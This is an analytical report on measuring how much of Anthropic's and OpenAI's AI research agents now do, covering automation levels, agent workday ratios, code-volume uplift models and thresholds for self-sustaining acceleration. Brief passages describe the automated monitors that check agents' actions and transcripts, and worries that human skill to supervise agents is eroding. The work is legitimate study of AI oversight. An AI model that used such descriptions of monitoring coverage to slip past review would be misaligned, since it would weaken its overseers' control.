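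In the research organisations, interactive agents worked 19 hours for every human hour in August, compared with six across the company. The researchers assumed that everyone worked a 40-hour week. If people worked 60 hours, the company-wide ratio would be four. According to Diario TI, the count of agent hours leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. If it includes shorter waits, agents were idle for some of those hours. An hour of an agent's time also isn't equal to an hour of a person's, so the ratio is better evidence of how much supervision people have taken on than of how much of their work AI now does.

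Customers divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, which suggests that expertise remains valuable even when people no longer type the code themselves.

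Since early 2025, the share of junior employees in Anthropic's technical departments has fallen from 21% to 14%, and their share of new technical hires from 27% to 9%. In April 2026, about a third of its managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI. Interviewers now mention autonomy and judgement more often in their notes on candidates, and knowledge of a particular field less often. One manager expected models to remain uneven in their abilities and so wanted people who could move between fields.

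These figures don't show that Anthropic has fewer junior engineers than before. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* points out that the company tripled in size in a year. Technical departments fell from 61% to 56% of staff over the same period. A company that started with 100 employees and those proportions would have had about 13 junior technical staff, and about 24 after growing to 300. Sales, finance and recruiting also grew faster than engineering, as they often do when a company expands, so AI may not be the only reason for the shift.

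The change could still make supervision harder in the long run. A columnist argues in Infobae's *Anthropic dejó de contratar juniors* (2026) that people learn to recognise bad code by making mistakes on small tasks beside someone more experienced, and that Claude has taken over those tasks. Anthropic's engineers raised a similar concern in 2025. A senior engineer said they could use Claude safely because they had learned the job "the hard way" and usually knew what a right answer should look like. Another worried more about losing the skill needed to supervise Claude than about losing the ability to write code alone.

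## Measures of how much research the models do

Few people can reliably judge how much faster AI makes them, and judging how much of a company's research AI does is even harder. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to estimate that share from records of individual research tasks. Both drew on a proposal that Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, published in June.

### Epoch AI's six levels

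Epoch AI's proposal, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), is named after O\*NET, a database that economists use to track automation. O\*NET describes about 1,000 US jobs and their tasks, but its descriptions are too broad for measuring how much AI research the models do. One task it lists for computer research scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could cover almost anything an AI researcher does.

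Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks at frontier AI companies, in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and experiments, building code and datasets, running jobs and systems, analysing results, and communicating them. Epoch AI tried to split a task wherever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. For example, watching a training run for problems is a separate task from keeping the cluster of machines working.

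Each task gets a rating for how far AI automates it, from AL0 to AL5 in Anthropic's notation. The right-hand column below applies these ratings to the invented experiment from earlier, in which a team tests whether a new way of ordering the training data makes a model better at mathematics.

| Level | AI's part in the task | The invented experiment at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL0, not used | None, or nothing useful | A researcher has the idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and reads the results |
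| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | The researcher asks a chatbot for the name of a library function |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI drafts the function that reorders the data, and the researcher checks every line |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | Agents write all the code and plot the results, but the researcher plans the comparison, chooses the settings and decides what to do when the first run looks odd |
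| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The researcher asks whether the new order helps. An agent plans the comparison, runs it and reports back, and the researcher has it repeat one run before accepting the answer |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent notices that mathematics scores have stalled, decides to test the order of the data, and adopts the new order when it works |

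AI could write every line of code at AL3, AL4 or AL5. The levels differ in who plans the work, makes the decisions and checks the result, so they cover much of what the share of code written by AI leaves out.

These measures are also harder to apply than a count of lines. Epoch AI's staff made its first ratings using their own judgement, and it calls the method quite subjective. If a researcher corrects an agent twice during a three-day job, one rater might call that supervision (AL4) and another might call it close direction (AL3).

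Epoch AI also notes that its list describes how people do research now. An agent might not need to write a memo summarising its findings for colleagues, and future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research. The share of tasks automated on a fixed list could then stay below 100% because some of those tasks no longer matter.

### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.

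Claude then investigated how people and agents had carried out the tasks and how much AI had contributed. A separate copy of Claude assigned the automation levels.

For August, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. The 90% includes the 26%, so Claude was at AL3 for roughly two thirds of the work, and less than a tenth was at AL2 or below. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, makes the two figures sound separate by writing that Claude also collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work.

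The 26% figure depends on the weight given to each category. Suppose a month's research consists of 90 checks on training runs, which would each take a person five minutes, and ten decisions about what to run next, which would each take half a day. If Claude leads all the checks and none of the decisions, it leads 90% of the tasks but only about 16% of the hours. Its contribution to improving the next model might be even smaller.

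Another weakness is that Claude is both investigator and grader. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and that the field has no standard method. Using a separate copy of Claude as the grader helps only with mistakes the two copies don't share. If Claude tends to mistake an agent's confident summary for evidence that the agent did the thinking, both copies would probably make that mistake.

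The records may also overstate the agents' share of the work. An agent's transcript records nearly every step, but a researcher may work out the key point away from the computer and write down only one line of instructions. A grader who reads that line and the agent's long transcript could easily conclude that the agent led the task. Human graders who had watched the work, or asked the people involved, could check a sample for this error.

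The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for such errors to explain easily, unless the errors also grew. But it may exaggerate how much Claude improved, because a six-step scale doesn't register progress within a step. If a quarter of the tasks were near the top of AL3 in February, a modest gain would have moved them to AL4.

The task list also comes from July. If Anthropic used the same list for February, it left out work that had stopped by the summer and may have included tasks that hardly anyone did in the winter. The starting month is not entirely clear either, because *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) dates the rise from March. That paper also describes AL4 work as completed "autonomously" with only high-level human supervision, a stronger claim than Epoch AI's definition, which lets the person correct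 the agent along the way.

### What supervision can mean with 30,000 agents

The count of about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August covers only the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that agents made that month, which is around 45 per agent per hour if divided evenly. A person supervising even five agents couldn't follow every step, so supervision at this scale mostly has to mean setting the task, checking occasionally and judging the result.

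Other AI systems check the individual steps. One checks every action before the agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Both are meant to catch dangerous behaviour rather than badly designed experiments, so the quality of AI-led research still depends on the person who asked for it, or on any other review the team has.

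Pistillo and colleagues also worry that the single percentage could hide a line of research in which Claude leads every task, from choosing experiments to analysing them, as long as people were closely involved in most other work. Two companies could both report 26%, one with Claude leading about a quarter of the tasks in every project and the other with Claude leading all the tasks in about a quarter of its projects. At the second company, AI would be much closer to improving itself without people. They want developers to report a level for each category of task and to flag any line of research where AI leads throughout.

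### Between 26% and 90%

Anthropic credits Claude with more than 80% of its merged code in May and more than 90% in September, but found that Claude led 26% of the research work in August. Subtracting the research percentage from a code percentage doesn't give the amount of work left to people, because the research percentage is a share of research tasks, many of which produce no merged code.

The index's figure for AL3 and above most resembles the code share, as one would expect, because AL3 is roughly the point at which AI does most of the typing. An engineer who divides a job into five parts, has Claude write each one and fits them together is working at AL3 without writing a line by hand. To reach AL4, Claude would also have to divide up the job, notice when parts conflict, and decide when the result is good enough to show someone.

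OpenAI's success rates suggest that much of the remaining work is in coding itself. Its agents did well at monitoring training runs and succeeded on their own in 72% of tasks that involved answering technical questions, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. They succeeded on their own in only 29% of tasks that involved building the environments where models are trained and tested, and slightly less often in tasks that involved code for serving models to users. Agents may write nearly all the code in both kinds of task, but they usually need help or fail.

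TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives broader averages for August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, but that effort does not lower the share of code counted as written by AI.

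### Evidence on research skill and judgement

An automation level describes how people and AI divide the work, which depends partly on what staff choose to delegate. Tests can measure more directly what a model can do. Anthropic cites several public tests in *When AI builds itself*. On one benchmark of reproducing research results, AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to scoring near the maximum fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR's tests could measure.

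Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development. According to Epoch AI, part of the reason is that a benchmark might test whether a model can adapt a small, old language model, while a researcher may have to coordinate five projects in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

The essay's own evidence covers open-ended engineering tasks, the speed of training code and the choice of the next step in a research project. It reports a 52-fold speed-up for training code. That is an impressive result, but the task suits agents because they can time the code after every change and keep whatever works. It also doesn't mean that research goes 52 times as fast. If running such code took up a tenth of a project, the speed-up would shorten the project by just under 10%.

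Choosing the next step is closer to what people usually mean by research judgement. Citing Anthropic's essay, Chan, Winter and colleagues write that AI systems can in some situations predict better than human experts which next steps are worth taking. They also cite other work that found the same for predicting which research ideas would succeed. Their paper isn't fully independent support for the essay, since Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote both.

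The value of such a comparison depends on which decisions the testers pick. If they favour decisions that later proved wrong, a model can beat the researcher on those without having better judgement overall. The size of the decisions also matters, because choosing whether to rerun a failed experiment or change its settings is much easier than choosing which of twenty projects to spend the next six months on.

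In at least one project at Anthropic, people made only the larger kind of decision. Pistillo and colleagues write that agents designed every experiment and that setting the direction was, in Anthropic's words, "the only meaningful role a human played". The project shows that agents can do the rest of the work when the question suits them. It would be at or very near AL4 in Epoch AI's scheme.

OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than AI at picking promising research directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher was confident of being better at telling which ideas deserve attention, but not that this would last long. The researchers are rating their own judgement, so they may be too generous. Their view is consistent with accounts from researchers in post-training (the later stages of making a model) and safety, who credited people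 with all the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models, although AI helped carry them out.

Models also still fail at some less ambitious work. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that GPT-6 can't complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Debugging an experiment also takes judgement, and a model that can't do it needs a person's help even if it proposes good experiments.

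### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Sam Altman had set the deadline for the intern in October 2025, along with a March 2028 deadline for a more capable automated researcher.

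The definition is fairly easy to satisfy. It sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completes one multi-day task in five could qualify. "Under human direction" also allows a person to step in repeatedly. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention.

The success rates come from an AI classifier that reads records of agents' sessions and estimates how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, which could raise the success rates if failures are harder to identify than successes. A researcher who gives up on a session may just close it, while one who gets a working result is likely to use it and leave a record.

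By November, OpenAI was reporting much better results for agents working on their own.

| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate for the longer tasks in October was well above the rate for the shorter ones in March. But researchers also changed what they delegated, and OpenAI warns that this may have affected the rates. The true gain was larger than the table shows if researchers gave agents harder work as models improved, and smaller if they learned which tasks to avoid.

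In September, OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to classify what its agents produced. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August, agents were producing more in every category, notably technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the text, but that is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a plan that directs a month of work may fit on one page.

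The growth in technical help also shows up outside the agents' records. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main internal support channels. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. People stop asking for help when they find it elsewhere, so these declines are good evidence that agents solve real problems, though they don't show how much time the agents save.

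The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level in August 2026, in records going back to January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its supply of computing power had also grown a lot. Researchers with more chips would run more experiments even if agents hadn't changed.

### Why agent workdays measure effort

OpenAI's most quoted measure is the number of agent workdays its research organisation uses for every human workday. An agent workday is eight hours of continuous work by AI. The ratio rose from a low of 0.5 to 3.1 in mid-August and 5.7 by the November post, about an elevenfold increase overall.

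The total number of hours that agents work is a measure of input. An agent that works for eight hours and fails adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in the same time. If a researcher gives the same problem to four agents and keeps the best answer, the total quadruples. If a new model does in one hour what used to take two, the total halves even though the result is the same.

eWeek describes the agents as "a parallel execution layer" around researchers, who decide what to do and hand out limited pieces of it. On that view, the ratio tells us how much work OpenAI gives to agents but can't tell us how many researchers they could replace. An organisation with a ratio of 5.7 doesn't have the equivalent of 5.7 extra researchers for each one it employs. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once by mid-October, and more than a tenth ran at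 least sixteen. They still have only one person's attention to divide among them.

An hour of agent work isn't a stable unit either. The median researcher's daily use of agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. That is about a fourfold increase, while agent hours per human hour grew only 1.8-fold. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one describes a typical researcher and the other a total. But spending at the 90th percentile also more than tripled, so each hour probably used more computing power or a more expensive model.

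Comparing companies is even harder, because they count agents in different ways and OpenAI's "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Anthropic's August ratio of 19 to one, for interactive agents in its research organisations, was about six times OpenAI's that month, but this does not show that Anthropic's agents did six times as much research per person.

OpenAI's November post also includes a survey that comes closer to measuring the value of coding agents. The company asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done with agents.

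That estimate assumes a team's output is proportional to its size. Most teams would lose their least productive members first, in which case the implied gain is smaller. Some respondents may also have assumed they could fall back on older agents, which would make the gain over having no agents larger. Even so, 1.7 is far below 5.7, and the answers suggest that OpenAI's researchers don't regard an agent workday as equal to one of theirs.

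OpenAI has also published a measure of output. It tracks its best models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Their scores have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the industry's frontier since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, during a period when the number of hours agents worked grew many times over.

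The extra hours were not necessarily wasted. Each further point on the index may take more work than the last, so researchers may have needed some acceleration just to keep the old pace. Much of the growth in agent use is also too recent to have affected models that OpenAI released earlier in the period. But the gap is a good reason not to treat a rise in agent workdays as a rise in research progress. OpenAI makes the same point about its code and usage figures, and expects overall progress to grow more slowly than those figures.

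### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic has a more direct reason to measure progress itself, because its Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". It has assessed that threshold by asking whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. The doubling has to last, so one good month wouldn't count.

The speedup also has to come from AI, which is the hardest part to establish. Anthropic has several times as many staff as at the end of 2024 and presumably far more computing power. If its models improved twice as fast as before, Anthropic would need to estimate how fast they would have improved with the same staff and chips but without Claude. Neither the code share nor the index provides that estimate.

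Anthropic's public position changed considerably during 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an earlier estimate from Anthropic that doubling overall progress would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Staff were reporting a fourfold gain, so the estimate implied that a gain of about 40-fold would be needed. Redwood Research was very sceptical, and guessed that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. By that guess, a true fourfold gain would already have put Anthropic close to doubling its progress.

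In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, the company still found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Yet in the November amendment to its prospectus, it told investors it might soon meet that threshold.

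Part of this shift may reflect real change over the summer, when Claude's share of AI-led work and the volume of code both rose steeply. But Anthropic could hardly have gone from needing ten times more uplift to nearly having enough within a year unless it also changed its view of how much uplift a doubling requires. If it did, Redwood Research's criticism was at least partly right. The warning in the prospectus may also reflect a lower standard of evidence than a finding in a risk report, because a company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to mention any risk that might soon become real.

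The warning isn't a statement that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Writing later in November, Pistillo and colleagues still describe the threshold as one the company may soon meet, although they cite METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their earlier rate, probably with help from AI. They add that Anthropic is considering whether to require human review and approval of certain decisions as agents take on more of the research, but hasn't said which ones.

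## Models of how code output affects research speed

Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of its overall progress, but its most dramatic figures are about code. Estimating the effect of faster coding on overall progress requires a model of how coding fits into the rest of research. The simplest is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If coding takes up a share p of the work and becomes k times faster, the work as a whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k) times faster.

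Suppose a researcher codes for 16 hours of a 40-hour week, so that p is 0.4. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the same work takes 25.6 hours (1.6 of coding and 24 of everything else), so the researcher is about 1.56 times as fast. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the other 24 hours would remain and the researcher would be about 1.67 times as fast. It would help more if AI kept the tenfold coding speedup and also made the other work 1.5 times as productive. The week's work would then take 17.6 hours, and the researcher would be about 2.3 times as fast.

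Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. On that assumption, the researcher could never produce more than 1.67 times as much code, because each project would still need as much reading and planning. Anthropic reported eight times as much code per engineer for the second quarter of 2026, so its staff must have changed the mix. For example, they might test five versions of an idea instead of one. If the extra code is useful, the gain is larger than Amdahl's law predicts.

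### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Kwa, a researcher at METR, infers what he calls researcher uplift from the eightfold figure (Kwa, 2026). An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as making every researcher twice as fast at everything. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, that AI helps only with code, and that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.

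He starts with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for output that needs more than one input. Research output is the quantity of code raised to the power β, multiplied by the quantity of other work raised to the power 1 − β, where β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. If other work stays the same and code output is multiplied by M, uplift is M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

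Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. Uplift would be 1.9 if coding took up 30% of the time and 4.3 if it took up 70%. It would exceed 2 only if coding took up more than a third of the time.

The Cobb-Douglas function also fixes how easily code can take the place of other work. A more general formula lets this vary through a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher σ is, the more easily extra code makes up for a shortage of other work. If coding becomes g times faster per hour, uplift is

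U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

Setting σ to 0 turns this formula into Amdahl's law, with β in place of p and g in place of k. Outsiders know M but not g, and the formula implies that M = g^σ / U^(σ−1). Solving the two equations together gives the uplift for any value of σ.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No speed-up is large enough | n/a | n/a |
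| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people have little reason to write more of it, so only a very large speed-up can explain eight times the volume, and that speed-up frees nearly all their coding time for other work. A modest speed-up can explain the same volume if code is a good substitute, because people then spend much more of their time coding. Kwa shows that the two effects almost cancel when M is close to e², or about 7.4. He considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible, because coding would have to be more than 23 times faster and take up less than 17% of people's time.

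It is a coincidence that the volume was 8, and the method works much less well for later figures. For the 45-fold volume that Anthropic reported for the third quarter, the same equations give an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5, 6.7 if it is 1 and 12 if it is 2. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing the share of time its researchers now spend on code.

Kwa also tries a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. That lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7, and he considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate.

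Research needs computing power as well as labour, so an uplift of 2.5 doesn't mean that Anthropic's models improve 2.5 times as fast. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is (speed of labour)^0.55 × (quantity of computing power)^0.45. If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. This could explain how Anthropic's staff could be more than twice as productive in the spring of 2026 while the company still denied that AI had doubled its progress.

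### Whether the new code is worth as much as the old

Kwa's weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. He accepts that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial worked on tasks both with and without AI, and they added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task with AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by the midpoint, about 1.8, reduces it to 4.4-fold, and the version of the model with low- and high-stakes code then gives an uplift of between 1.8 and 2.1.

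He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code when this growth began, so a switch from concise people to wordy models can't explain the rest of the growth. The argument is good but not conclusive, because people who no longer read the code have less reason to keep it short.

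A second problem is that some code works but barely matters. Staff at METR have used agents to build a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check. Both were of some use, but nobody would have done them by hand. If agents make a task 25 times faster, it becomes worth doing even if an hour spent on it by hand would have been worth only a twenty-fifth as much as an hour of ordinary coding. Many extra tests also add little, because the first test of a function catches most of its faults.

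Experiments have the same problem, because researchers try the most promising ones first. Suppose a team's best idea is worth 100 points, its second-best 50, its third-best 33, and its nth-best 100/n. Without AI, the team can test four ideas, worth 208 points in total. With AI, it can test 32, worth 406. Eight times as many experiments, and perhaps eight times as much code, produce slightly less than twice the value.

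Kwa's formulas allow for some of this, because each extra unit of code adds less than the one before. But he assumes that people stop writing code when it is no longer the best use of their time. He acknowledges that they may also write it because directing agents is fun or because their employer encourages it.

He notes at the top of the post that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. His colleague Nate Rush thought an uplift of 2 was plausible but objected to concluding so much from a single metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of only about 1.6.

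Several readers disputed the assumption about how researchers divide their time. One argued that someone confident that code is a poor substitute for other research work should instead conclude from the eightfold volume that Anthropic's staff are writing too much code. The same reader suspected that most of the new code was for products such as Claude Code. Such code can be worth writing because it wins customers, but it doesn't speed up research. Another reader, who builds software with agents, said that the shortage was now of good product ideas. Agents let the team test more ideas at lower cost, but the team found good ones about as often as before.

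The objection about product code seems the most serious, because it doesn't depend on anyone behaving irrationally. Anthropic's figure covers the whole company, which sells software. Readers also suggested a simple way to settle whether AI code is wordier than human code: have a model delete every unnecessary line from samples of both and compare how much is left.

### Where the gains stop

Two studies from outside the AI developers follow code through the later stages of software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compares how their output changed.

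| Output per developer | With autocomplete and coding agents (without AI = 1) |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at nearly every stage. Lines of code rose 17-fold, more than twice the rise Anthropic reported for the second quarter, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used them. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports Demirer's explanation that people still have to do some of the later work because AI isn't good at it.

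The number of releases is an imperfect measure of output, because a team can put more into each release without releasing more often. The most independent agents also can't publish releases, so the study attributes no effect to them at that stage. Even so, the table is a strong reason not to treat the amount of code written as a measure of finished work.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between what AI produces and the human effort that follows is 0.25, half the lowest value Kwa considers plausible. In his formulas, a σ of 0.25 would mean that coding at Anthropic had become about 270 times faster and took up less than 2% of researchers' time, which is hard to believe. If coding had instead become ten times faster, only three times as much code would be justified, and uplift would be about 2. The rest of the eightfold volume would then be code that wasn't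 worth the time people spent on it or wasn't for research. The two elasticities don't measure quite the same thing, since one describes the steps from code to a published program and the other the mix of work in research. But the comparison shows how much Kwa's result depends on people using their time well.

The second study describes a company with almost the same share of AI-written code as Anthropic. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limits on AI use. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, up from almost none.

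Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounted for only part of that rise, with an estimated effect of 1.46-fold by the end when developers were compared only with colleagues in the same month. Developers' output rose about 12% when they started using AI, and rose further as they gained experience. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

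The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers reverted about the same proportion of changes as before, so the faster pace doesn't seem to have caused an obvious drop in quality, but He and colleagues had no data on incidents or on how easy the new code will be to maintain.

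The gain also depended on the age of the codebase. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. That matches the experience of the teams at AI developers whose best results came from new projects.

At this company, therefore, pull requests roughly doubled as the AI-written share reached about 90%, and AI perhaps accounted for a 1.5-fold increase. The company mostly used older agents than Anthropic did in September 2026, and its staff build business software, so the ratio may not apply to Anthropic. But a company can clearly reach 90% without a tenfold gain, even in pull requests, which are easy to inflate.

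### Computing power as a limit on experiments

AI developers often have more code ready to run than chips to run it on. If a team has 1,000 chips and each experiment needs 100 of them for a day, the team can run ten experiments a day, whether its agents write ten programs or eighty. Agents can still help by making the experiments more efficient, choosing better ones or finding smaller tests that answer the same question, but writing code faster doesn't do any of that by itself.

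Experiments already use most of the computing power that AI developers devote to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and final training runs used the other 10%.

It is still unclear how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The answer depends largely on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, a fixed stock of chips allows many experiments, but if they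 have to test an idea near full size, each experiment needs more compute with every generation of models.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. OpenAI's November survey gives a rough answer. Researchers would give up 40% of their headcount but only 30% of their computing power to keep their agents, so they evidently value a given percentage of computing power more than the same percentage of headcount. If labour and computing power combine as in Greenblatt's formula, the two answers imply exponents of about 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for computing power. Losing 40% of the headcount would then cut a team's output by about 19%, so keeping the agents would raise output by roughly 23%. This is a rough estimate from the median answers to two hypothetical questions, but it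 is far below any gain that the volume of code would suggest.

### When acceleration would sustain itself

A faster research team builds a better model, which in turn makes the team faster. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop produces what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no people or computing power. Each of the loop's three links has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three elasticities exceeds 1.

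| Link | Estimated strength |
| --- | --- |
| More research effort leads to more efficient algorithms | About 1 |
| More capable AI adds to research effort | Unknown |
| More efficient algorithms lead to more capable AI | About 6.5 |

The first estimate is 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the quantity of research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 comes from the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as an equivalent increase in compute. For the product to exceed 1, the missing number must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its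 research productivity by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues assess how close AI developers are to meeting this condition by looking at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code. Anthropic's best model at the time scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8, and there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated their uplift from AI at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the required 15%. Research productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to meet the condition over the whole period.

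The paper cites the eightfold code figure as loose evidence of AI's effect on productivity but does not use it in this calculation. Even if eight times the code meant eight times the research, the gain would be only 14% per point. With Kwa's uplift of 2.83, the gain would be under 7%.

Staff probably overestimated their gains, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. They also get their 9% by treating a gain in people's productivity as a gain in all research effort, although people are only one input. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, a fourfold uplift gives only about 5% per point. Both corrections make self-sustaining acceleration look further off.

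Other uncertainties point the opposite way. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year when all stages of training are included. Using ten instead of three lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect of each extra point has probably been growing, because better models can now take on whole experiments, whereas earlier ones saved a few minutes of typing.

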